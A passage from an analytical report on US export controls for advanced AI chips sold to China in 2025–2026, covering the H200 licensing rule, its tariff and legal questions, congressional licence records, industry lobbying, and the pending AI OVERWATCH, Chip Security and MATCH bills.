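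A designer could get a Blackwell chip under both limits by disabling part of it. Trump had said in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell with 30% to 50% less power, and half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000. But the rule's volume limit makes this difficult. An exporter may send China no more than 50% of the amount of a product that it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so none could be sent to China. BIS also says in its summary that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

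The volume limit is expressed in "shipments" in the rule's introduction and in total TPP in the binding text. The two measures are equivalent for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in America, it could send China 500,000, a third of the combined total. The count starts from the date the product first went on sale, so sales from 2024 help to raise the limit. But the limit grows only while American customers keep buying the same model, and most of them want newer ones.

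The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for Americans. This would be hard to prove, because TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related versions of one manufacturing process, and buyers everywhere were short of chips. Nvidia could easily satisfy the condition with H200s already in stock, but for newly made ones, officials would have to judge what TSMC would otherwise have produced.

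Before export, an independent American laboratory has to test each shipment in the United States, though it may test a sample from a batch instead of every chip. The laboratory can have no financial interest in the deal, and it checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed against the application. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes this as testing of "performance and security", but the specifications listed in the rule all measure performance. The test would reveal a chip more powerful than the seller had declared, but it cannot show where the chip goes afterwards.

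For that, BIS relies on what the exporter learns from the buyer. The exporter certifies that the chips are not for military use or for anyone on the Entity List, describes the buyer's physical security, and explains how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

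Under one condition that could matter to safety advocates, a buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s without that agreement. But the rule doesn't mention publication, and BIS would have trouble proving which chips a company had used to train a model.

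### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The US Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The 2018 law that gives BIS its powers also forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The 15% deal seemed to conflict with both, and the White House press secretary said at the time that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

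The government could defend the payment as a fee for a service, which it is allowed to charge exporters. The Supreme Court limited such fees in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), a case about a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value. The justices unanimously struck down the charge on exports, because a cargo's value is a poor guide to how much the exporter uses the harbour. A share of chip revenue, which would be $150 million on sales of $1 billion, has even less to do with the cost of reviewing a licence application.

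Nvidia and AMD could not sell the chips without a licence, so a payment required to get one looks much like a tax, although the administration could also argue that the companies had volunteered to pay. They had the clearest right to sue, but they also wanted the sales.

For the H200, the administration used a legally safer method, a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could ordinarily have shipped it straight to China. Under the January rule, however, case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to ship the same chips to China from anywhere else. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to America for testing, and customs officers charge a 25% tariff on their arrival. Morgan Lewis'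 *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the government imposed the tariff when it issued the rule, using the same performance thresholds.

The legal basis for the tariff is Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. This is a stronger basis than the 15% deal had, but the tariff could still be challenged. It exempts chips imported for American data centres, so it falls largely on chips that will soon be re-exported, and a court might decide that it is in effect a tax on exports. The government would also have to explain why chips that spend only a short time in an American laboratory threaten national security. Under customs law, importers normally get back nearly all the duty on goods they re-export, so the arrangement raises money only if the government withholds the refund.

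Whether or not courts would uphold the payment, it does not make a chip less useful to China's military. It also works against the administration's reason for allowing the sales. If Nvidia passes the tariff on to its customers, American chips become more expensive in China and Huawei's become more attractive.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Kessler defended the January rule by saying H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

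Most of the dependence they have in mind comes from software. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has built up since 2007, and moving a large program to Huawei's chips takes skilled engineers months. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to switch. Huawei then loses the income from those sales, along with the bug reports and improvements that many users would bring.

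The argument depends on each H200 taking a sale from Huawei, which is doubtful when Chinese buyers are short of chips. Suppose Huawei can make 800,000 chips and Chinese companies want 1.5 million. Nvidia could sell them up to 700,000 chips and Huawei would still sell all of its own, so the American chips would add to China's supply. Nvidia would reduce Huawei's sales only if it sold more than 700,000.

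Prices suggest the shortage was real. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing's limits on imports explain some of the increase, but buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei could supply enough good chips.

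The argument also works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent. Within a month of Trump's announcement, his AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. Officials in Biden's NSC had made a similar prediction, arguing that China buys a foreign product only until its own firms can make it.

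The technology publication The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy limited quantities of the H200 for training models. The total might be under 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors where possible. China would get American chips for training, where its own are weakest, and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic firms. This is almost the worst combination for the United States, because the sales would help Chinese companies build better models without taking much business from Huawei.

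Supporters of the sales still have some evidence. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules without a special exception. The orders show that Chinese companies want to stay with Nvidia when their government lets them. But they also weaken the case for the January rule, because they show that Nvidia can keep Chinese developers using its software without selling them H200s.

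### The licence records

Companies normally tell BIS about planned sales in confidence. The 2018 export control law lets Congress publish this information if secrecy would harm the national interest, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee did so on 19 November 2026. Brian Mast, its Republican chairman, called the release the most detailed in the law's history. The release gave new evidence to members of Congress who wanted stricter controls.

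The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese owners or headquarters, and BIS had approved 879,868. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
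| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |

The AMD chips in the table add up to 300,000, which leaves 579,868 of the total for Nvidia. That matches the Washington Post's count of "almost 580,000", as reported in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). About 308,000 of the Nvidia chips were for companies not in the table.

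Measured by TPP, the approved chips together equal about 980,000 H100s. That is almost 20 times what Biden's diffusion rule would by default have let a country such as Poland buy under ordinary licences over three years.

The volume limit may have prevented some of these sales. To export all 579,868 H200s, Nvidia would need to have sold about 1.16 million to American customers. AMD would need to have sold 600,000 MI325Xs in the United States. Neither company publishes its sales by model.

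Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the approvals were "not that many", because BIS had agreed to only about one chip in four. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials were evidently not approving everything. The ratio is right (879,868 ÷ 3.4 million ≈ 26%), but Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the totals requested and approved as coming from the same 21 applications. That and the repeated figure of 75,000 suggest that officials mostly cut the quantities rather than rejecting applications.

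Chris McGuire, the former NSC official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips had gone to companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies. He doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The four companies on the Pentagon's list (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, so his percentage is correct. But these figures count chips that were approved, while McGuire described them as "shipped".

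Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips. The list mainly affects who can do business with the Pentagon, and BIS has its own, narrower definition of a military user. According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. But Tencent had been on it since January 2025, so officials knew the Pentagon's view of at least one of the largest buyers.

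The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also says that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales. Mast named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, and called them fake companies. The New York Times had found that both had empty offices and links to firms under sanctions. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales to them, which leaves open whether it did. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion "low" in every application. If Mast is right about the two firms, the customer checks in the January rule depend on exporters who fail to identify bad customers.

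BIS replied that it had a long record of openness with Congress about these licences and that several agencies took part in each decision. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

### How many chips arrived

The tables the committee released, dated 11 May 2026, mark the approved sales "Approved, not shipped". They do not cover deliveries after that day. Reuters reported the same month that the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200 and that none had received any.

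In July, Kessler told the committee that Nvidia had begun to ship but that "very few" chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him calling the amount a "very small quantity". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

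By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to bring them into the mainland, two people told Reuters. One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months, and three said small numbers had arrived through intermediaries. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the stored chips had already been exported.

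The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, or some $35,000 a chip including the rest of the machine. If Nvidia charged $30,000 a chip, those sales came to about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would have brought in about $18 billion. According to Kessler's testimony, nearly all of the Hong Kong stock must have arrived after mid-July. Either the sources overstated the number, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold. A stockpile of 600,000 would also slightly exceed the total BIS had approved for Nvidia by May.

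By the better-supported estimate, tens of thousands of licensed H200s reached companies in mainland China, a small fraction of the number BIS had approved. The 25% tariff on that quarter's sales would have raised about $600 million if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Huang's brief absence, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia also left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. One likely reason is that Beijing was letting in so few of the chips. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, blamed China's import limits for the low sales. But Nvidia was also under political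 pressure at home, and BIS had announced its limits on renting compute to Chinese companies the day before Kress spoke.

The halt was Nvidia's own decision. Three days later Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. The January rule was still in force, so BIS could keep approving H200 sales even while Nvidia declined to sell the chip.

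## What the controls cost industry and how companies lobbied, 2025 to 2026

By mid-2026 Nvidia was selling almost no AI chips to China, but its revenue in the quarter that ended in July was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. It assumed no Chinese sales of data-centre processors in its forecast for the next quarter. Yet in 2025 it had raised its lobbying spending almost eightfold, and most of the bills it lobbied on were meant to limit exports of its chips.

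### What the chipmakers lost

According to its annual reports, Nvidia got about 26% of its revenue from customers in mainland China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2022, before the controls, and 13% in the year to January 2025. In dollars, though, those sales more than doubled, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under the export limits and selling them to Chinese companies.

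The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 interrupted this trade. Nvidia had already made or ordered billions of dollars' worth of H20s, and few buyers outside China wanted a chip that weak. Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended that month show revenue of $44.06 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products) of 61.0%. Without the H20 charges the margin would have been 71.3%, so the write-down came to about

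(71.3% − 61.0%) × $44.06 billion ≈ $4.5 billion.

Nvidia recovered nearly $200 million of this in the next quarter, when it sold some of the stock to a customer outside China.

The write-down covers only goods that Nvidia had paid for or promised to pay for. The company also told investors that it had failed to ship $2.5 billion of H20s before the quarter ended and would lose about $8 billion of sales the next quarter. Together, those sales would have added about 12% to its revenue over the two quarters.

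AMD lost less money than Nvidia, but a similar share of its revenue. It took a charge of about $800 million on its MI308 chip in the second quarter of 2025. That was roughly 10% of its revenue for the quarter, about the same proportion as Nvidia's H20 write-down. AMD expected the licence requirement to cost it $1.5 billion in sales over the year. It later reversed part of the charge after it began selling the MI308 in China under licence.

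The usual estimate of Nvidia's loss since then is much larger. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a news article from autumn 2025, reported that the company could make as much as $50 billion from AI chips in China over the next year. At Nvidia's mid-2026 rate of sales, about $385 billion a year, that would be 13% of revenue, the same share as before the H20 restrictions.

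This figure overstates what the American controls cost. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved, so Nvidia would not have made all of those sales under looser American rules. TSMC also has limited capacity, and it can use any capacity not taken by Chinese orders to fill others. As long as American and Gulf companies are waiting for chips, Nvidia loses little by selling to them instead. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China, about 2% of its revenue.

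Nvidia could lose more in the long run if Huawei uses its home market to become a rival worldwide. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, cites a forecast by the investment firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% at the end of 2026, when Huawei will have about half. The American and Chinese governments both contributed to that fall, and the forecast doesn't separate their effects.

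### The toolmakers' larger exposure

Companies that make chipmaking equipment depend on China more than Nvidia now does. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from there (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Toolmakers also earn money for years after a sale by servicing the machines, so a ban on servicing would cut off income from equipment that Chinese factories already own. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, originally banned servicing restricted tools, but lawmakers replaced the ban during negotiations with a requirement to get American permission.

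In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by companies on the list. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip equipment, told investors that the rule would cost it about $600 million in its next financial year, around 2% of its revenue. That November BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China, and the company expected to recover the sales.

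### The GAIN AI Act

The chipmakers' main legislative fight of 2025 was over the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote it to let American customers buy advanced chips before their makers could sell them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A supporter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) described the aim as "serve American buyers first". Suppose Nvidia had 100,000 chips ready and a Chinese company wanted all of them. If American companies ordered 60,000, Nvidia could export at most 40,000 and would also have to show that the export would not make any American customer wait.

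Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, joined hawks and safety advocates in supporting the GAIN AI Act. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* explains that the bill would have preserved the two companies' access to hardware over Chinese rivals. Microsoft had opposed the diffusion rule's caps on middle-tier countries, which would have limited what its own data centres there could offer, but GAIN put the burden on Microsoft's suppliers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, also backed the bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

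Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, Nvidia argued that there was no evidence of American buyers failing to get high-end chips on time. If that was true, the bill would have done little good but also little harm to Nvidia, which could easily have met the bill's condition because no American customers were waiting. Nvidia would still have had to prove this for every sale, and Chinese customers could never be sure that a late American bid wouldn't displace their orders. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued more generally that the bill would weaken the American position it was meant to protect.

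The White House had its own reasons for opposing the bill. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks, the President's AI adviser, urged Republican senators in September to drop it. The administration feared that the bill would undermine its plan to spread American chips around the world and conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China.

That month the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), without GAIN, by 231 votes to 196. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the Senate passed its own version with GAIN in October, by 77 to 20. The vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't show that 77 senators wanted GAIN.

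On 3 December the negotiators who were combining the two versions left GAIN out. The same day Huang met Trump and, separately, a group of Republican senators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, some of the senators called their meeting productive, but John Kennedy of Louisiana remained sceptical. Democrats, who had not been invited, wanted Huang to testify in public. Five days later Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China.

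Congress rejected GAIN, but the January 2026 rule on H200 sales imposed a condition similar to the bill's central requirement. Exporters had to certify that their sales to China would not delay any American order. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) had called the bill's defeat a "massive lobbying win". Nvidia did still benefit from facing a regulation instead of a law, because BIS could change the regulation by itself, while only Congress could have repealed the law.

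### What the disclosure records show

American law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying the federal government, and to name the bills and agencies concerned. They don't have to divide the total by issue. Nvidia spent about $640,000 in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia's H20 China sales resume after Jensen meets Trump* (2025), and $4.97 million in 2025, according to Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*. Anthropic's spending also grew quickly, and in 2026 it overtook Nvidia's:

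| Quarter | Nvidia ($ million) | Anthropic ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2025 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| April–June 2025 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| April–June 2026 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

These are small sums for such companies. Nvidia's sales in mid-2026 brought in $4.97 million about every seven minutes. Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 alone, three times as much as Nvidia, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

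Nvidia's reports show that chip exports were a priority. NVIDIA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists five subject areas but names specific bills only under trade: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the next defence bill. It lists the same five staff lobbyists for every subject. Four had held government posts, two mainly under Republicans and two mainly under Democrats. One had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House committee that oversees export controls.

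Some of the higher totals that have circulated are poorly supported. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped to run. Turner's *Brian Mast* (2026), which summarises the CBS report, gives $1.8 million for the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2025 and nearly $5 million for Nvidia. Both sums include lobbying on subjects unrelated to China. Together they come to about $6.8 million, and Pritchard could not find the other $3.7 million in the filings.

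The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, also gives higher figures. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the amounts reported by outside lobbying firms to the companies' totals, which would count some money twice because those totals should already include what the companies pay the firms.

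CBS reported that Teter spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick, several times a day, according to three people who knew of his communications. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that Teter had co-opted the association to fight stricter controls. A quarterly spending figure shows very little about such access to officials.

### The "doomer" charge

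Nvidia also attacked the people behind the restrictions. In its statement on GAIN, it compared the bill to Biden's diffusion rule, which it said was based on "doomer science fiction". "Doomer" is Silicon Valley slang for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes a campaign to portray a Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia, and traces the label to disputes over effective altruism. The campaign shocked the bill's Republican supporters. Banks replied on Steve Bannon's podcast that nothing was more "America First" than keeping American chips from the country's enemies.

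The charge has some basis in the history of the controls. A foundation worried about AI catastrophe paid to launch CSET, whose former researchers helped plan the 2022 rule, and safety groups have backed most of the later restrictions. But the charge doesn't fit GAIN well. The bill would have sent more chips to American AI developers, sooner, which would have done little for anyone who wanted to slow AI everywhere. Microsoft and Amazon were building data centres as fast as they could and had no reason to support a plan to halt the technology.

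A similar campaign followed in January 2026, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee prepared to vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over chip licences. Conservative commentators posted very similar attacks on the bill, many claiming it would weaken Trump. Sacks replied "Correct" to one post that blamed former Obama and Biden staff and singled out Amodei for hiring some of them.

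Anthropic had indeed hired former Biden officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the 2022 rule. But the bill's sponsor was Brian Mast, a Republican who supports Trump. At the committee's meeting, McCaul, whose former aide was lobbying for Nvidia, said people who would profit from the chip sales were funding the campaign against the bill. The claim can't be checked against lobbying reports, which don't itemise payments to online commentators. The committee approved the bill by a large majority.

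Elizabeth Warren gave the most direct answer to the charge when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, she says she wants to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence", and that whatever Americans think about regulating AI, none she has met would let China's military use American AI against them. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, had just told the hearing that America must win the AI race. They disagree about how fast American companies should go, but both want the chips kept out of China.

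### Money on the side of the controls

Some of the lobbying money on chip exports supports stricter controls, which Anthropic favors. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and lists export controls first among the subjects. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," which isn't true of chip exports.

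In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. The group's stated causes include export controls on chips. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had backed GAIN. The gift was four times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025, though only part of the group's work concerns chips.

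Groups that oppose strict rules on AI developers have received larger sums. One such network, Leading the Future, raised more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee. These donors were mainly concerned with laws on AI models, so their gifts are poor evidence about lobbying on chip exports. Nvidia has since formed its own political action committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*.

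Anthropic's critics say it profits from the policy it promotes. In October 2025 Sacks, talking about AI regulation in general, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of using public fear to get rules that favoured it. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Amodei responded with a blog post about how much Anthropic cooperates with the administration.

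Chip controls could benefit Anthropic commercially. Chinese companies offer models at low prices or for free, and a chip shortage makes it harder for them to improve those models or serve many customers. Anthropic also buys enormous amounts of computing power, so any chip that doesn't go to China might reach Anthropic sooner or at a lower price.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with Chinese owners, and Amodei later said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Communist Party. That is some evidence of conviction, though the decision also kept possible rivals from learning from its models. Not all of Anthropic's business ties give it a reason to support the controls. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company, which also uses Nvidia's chips.

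A company with a stake in export controls can still be right about them, as an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and Nvidia shows. In April 2025, while defending the diffusion rule, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia told it to stop telling "tall tales". In December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did "regretfully" believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

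### The effort of September 2026

Congress took up stronger bills again in 2026, and in July Senate leaders put three of them into the next defence bill. An article reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) reported that all three faced significant opposition from the technology industry, with different companies lobbying on each. The administration had not yet taken a public position.

Nvidia and AMD spent weeks asking the White House and senior Commerce officials to intervene, according to Mills, who relays a Politico report of 29 September. Both companies wanted the AI OVERWATCH Act removed or softened, and they objected to proposed changes to the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after sale. They again argued that broad restrictions would speed up the development of China's own chip industry.

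The timing drew attention to how close Huang was to the President. A week before the report, he and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended the state dinner for Xi Jinping. Warren had written to Trump beforehand, asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. On the day of the report, Huang was due at the White House to meet Trump and the Speaker of the House.

The effort had failed by December, at least for the main provisions. On the morning of Huang's testimony, Scott became the last congressional leader to agree to include the three bills in the final defence bill. During the hearing, Huang indicated that he now supported such a measure. Banks said that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN, but that figure was the company's total lobbying spending for 2025 on all subjects. Nvidia spent about $3.4 million in the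 second half of the year, when GAIN was before Congress, and only part of that can have gone towards fighting the bill.

### How much the lobbying explains

Nvidia did not get its best policy results when it spent most on lobbying. It spent least in the second quarter of 2025, just before the administration agreed to license the H20, and most in the third, just before the Senate passed GAIN. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) noted at the time that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Companies also spend more when they feel threatened, so six quarters of data can't show what the money achieved.

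Huang's personal access to Trump probably mattered more. In a July 2025 speech, Trump recalled that he had thought of breaking up Nvidia before he learned about the company and met Huang, which suggests that he had started with no settled view. Within five months he had approved the H20 and offered China the H200. By late 2026 the two were close enough that Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. That November, senior Democrats in both chambers of Congress opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia.

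Trade diplomacy explains part of the loosening, because the administration also relaxed controls that mattered little to Nvidia. S&P Global reported that on 2 July 2025, shortly before the H20 decision, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions it had imposed in May on selling chip-design software to China. In November, the administration suspended the rule on Entity List subsidiaries. In both cases, it wanted China to keep supplying rare earths. Diplomacy explains the decision to allow H200 sales less well, because Trump announced no Chinese concession in return and Beijing then kept most of the chips out.

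The effect of officials' convictions is harder to separate from that of lobbying. Sacks and Lutnick both argued that China should depend on American chips, and the administration applied the same idea in the Gulf, where it had no trade war to settle. But Huang had repeatedly made this argument to both men. They may have believed it already, or he may have persuaded them. Since lobbying can work by persuading officials, their sincerity doesn't show that it had no effect.

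The trade talks and the administration's own beliefs would probably have led to some loosening in 2025 even without Nvidia's lobbying, most likely for the H20. Nvidia's influence is clearer in the H200 decision, which went well beyond what the trade truce required. Huang still did not get everything he wanted, because Trump kept Blackwell chips out of the offer.

Nvidia did best when one person could make the decision. Trump could approve exports of the H20 and H200 without a vote, and his administration's opposition helped defeat GAIN in private negotiations between the House and Senate. Nvidia did worse with congressional committees, where it had to persuade many members who had their own reasons to worry about China and who, by late 2026, also had to answer to constituents about reports of smuggled chips.

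## Congress moves to restrict sales by law, 2026

The President can loosen a BIS regulation without Congress, as Trump did for the H20 and the H200. In July 2026 senators tried to limit that power by adding three bills to their draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Faisal notes that Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text is very likely to become law. The GAIN AI Act had reached the Senate's version a year earlier, but negotiators dropped it from the final one.

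| Bill | What it would do | Senate sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and set conditions for weaker ones | Jim Banks |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where advanced chips are after export | Tom Cotton |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment as the United States does | Pete Ricketts |

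All three sponsors are Republicans, but each bill has supporters in both parties. China's embassy in Washington said Beijing would "firmly reject" negative content about China in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve its version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, had modelled it on the law for large arms sales. The bill would require the government to send Congress the details of a licence for advanced chips before it took effect. Congress would have 30 days to review the sale and could pass a resolution to stop it.

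The President could veto that resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. Advance notice might matter more than the power to block. Congress published the H200 licence records in November 2026, about six months after the last approvals they covered. Under Mast's bill, members would have known about each sale before the chips shipped and could have objected in public.

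Banks's summary of his version, which the Indiana radio station WBIW published as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists a ban and a certification but no 30-day review. The ban covers "the most advanced AI chips" and lasts 18 months. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the ban would expire in mid-2028, more than six months before his term ends.

Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, so the ban would at first change little about what Nvidia can sell, but it would stop the President from reversing that policy. Trump has said he might allow a weakened Blackwell, and whether the law would prevent that depends on how the final text defines the banned chips.

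For weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress before approving a licence that the sale would not:

- reduce American supply or divert factory capacity
- break the existing rules on who may use the chips and for what
- help unauthorised parties to gain remote access

Under the January rule, the exporter makes similar promises to BIS. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application that Mast's committee released, and officials could say they had relied on the companies. Banks's bill would make officials themselves answerable to Congress for the claim. The bill also prohibits blanket approvals for exports to China and other countries of concern.

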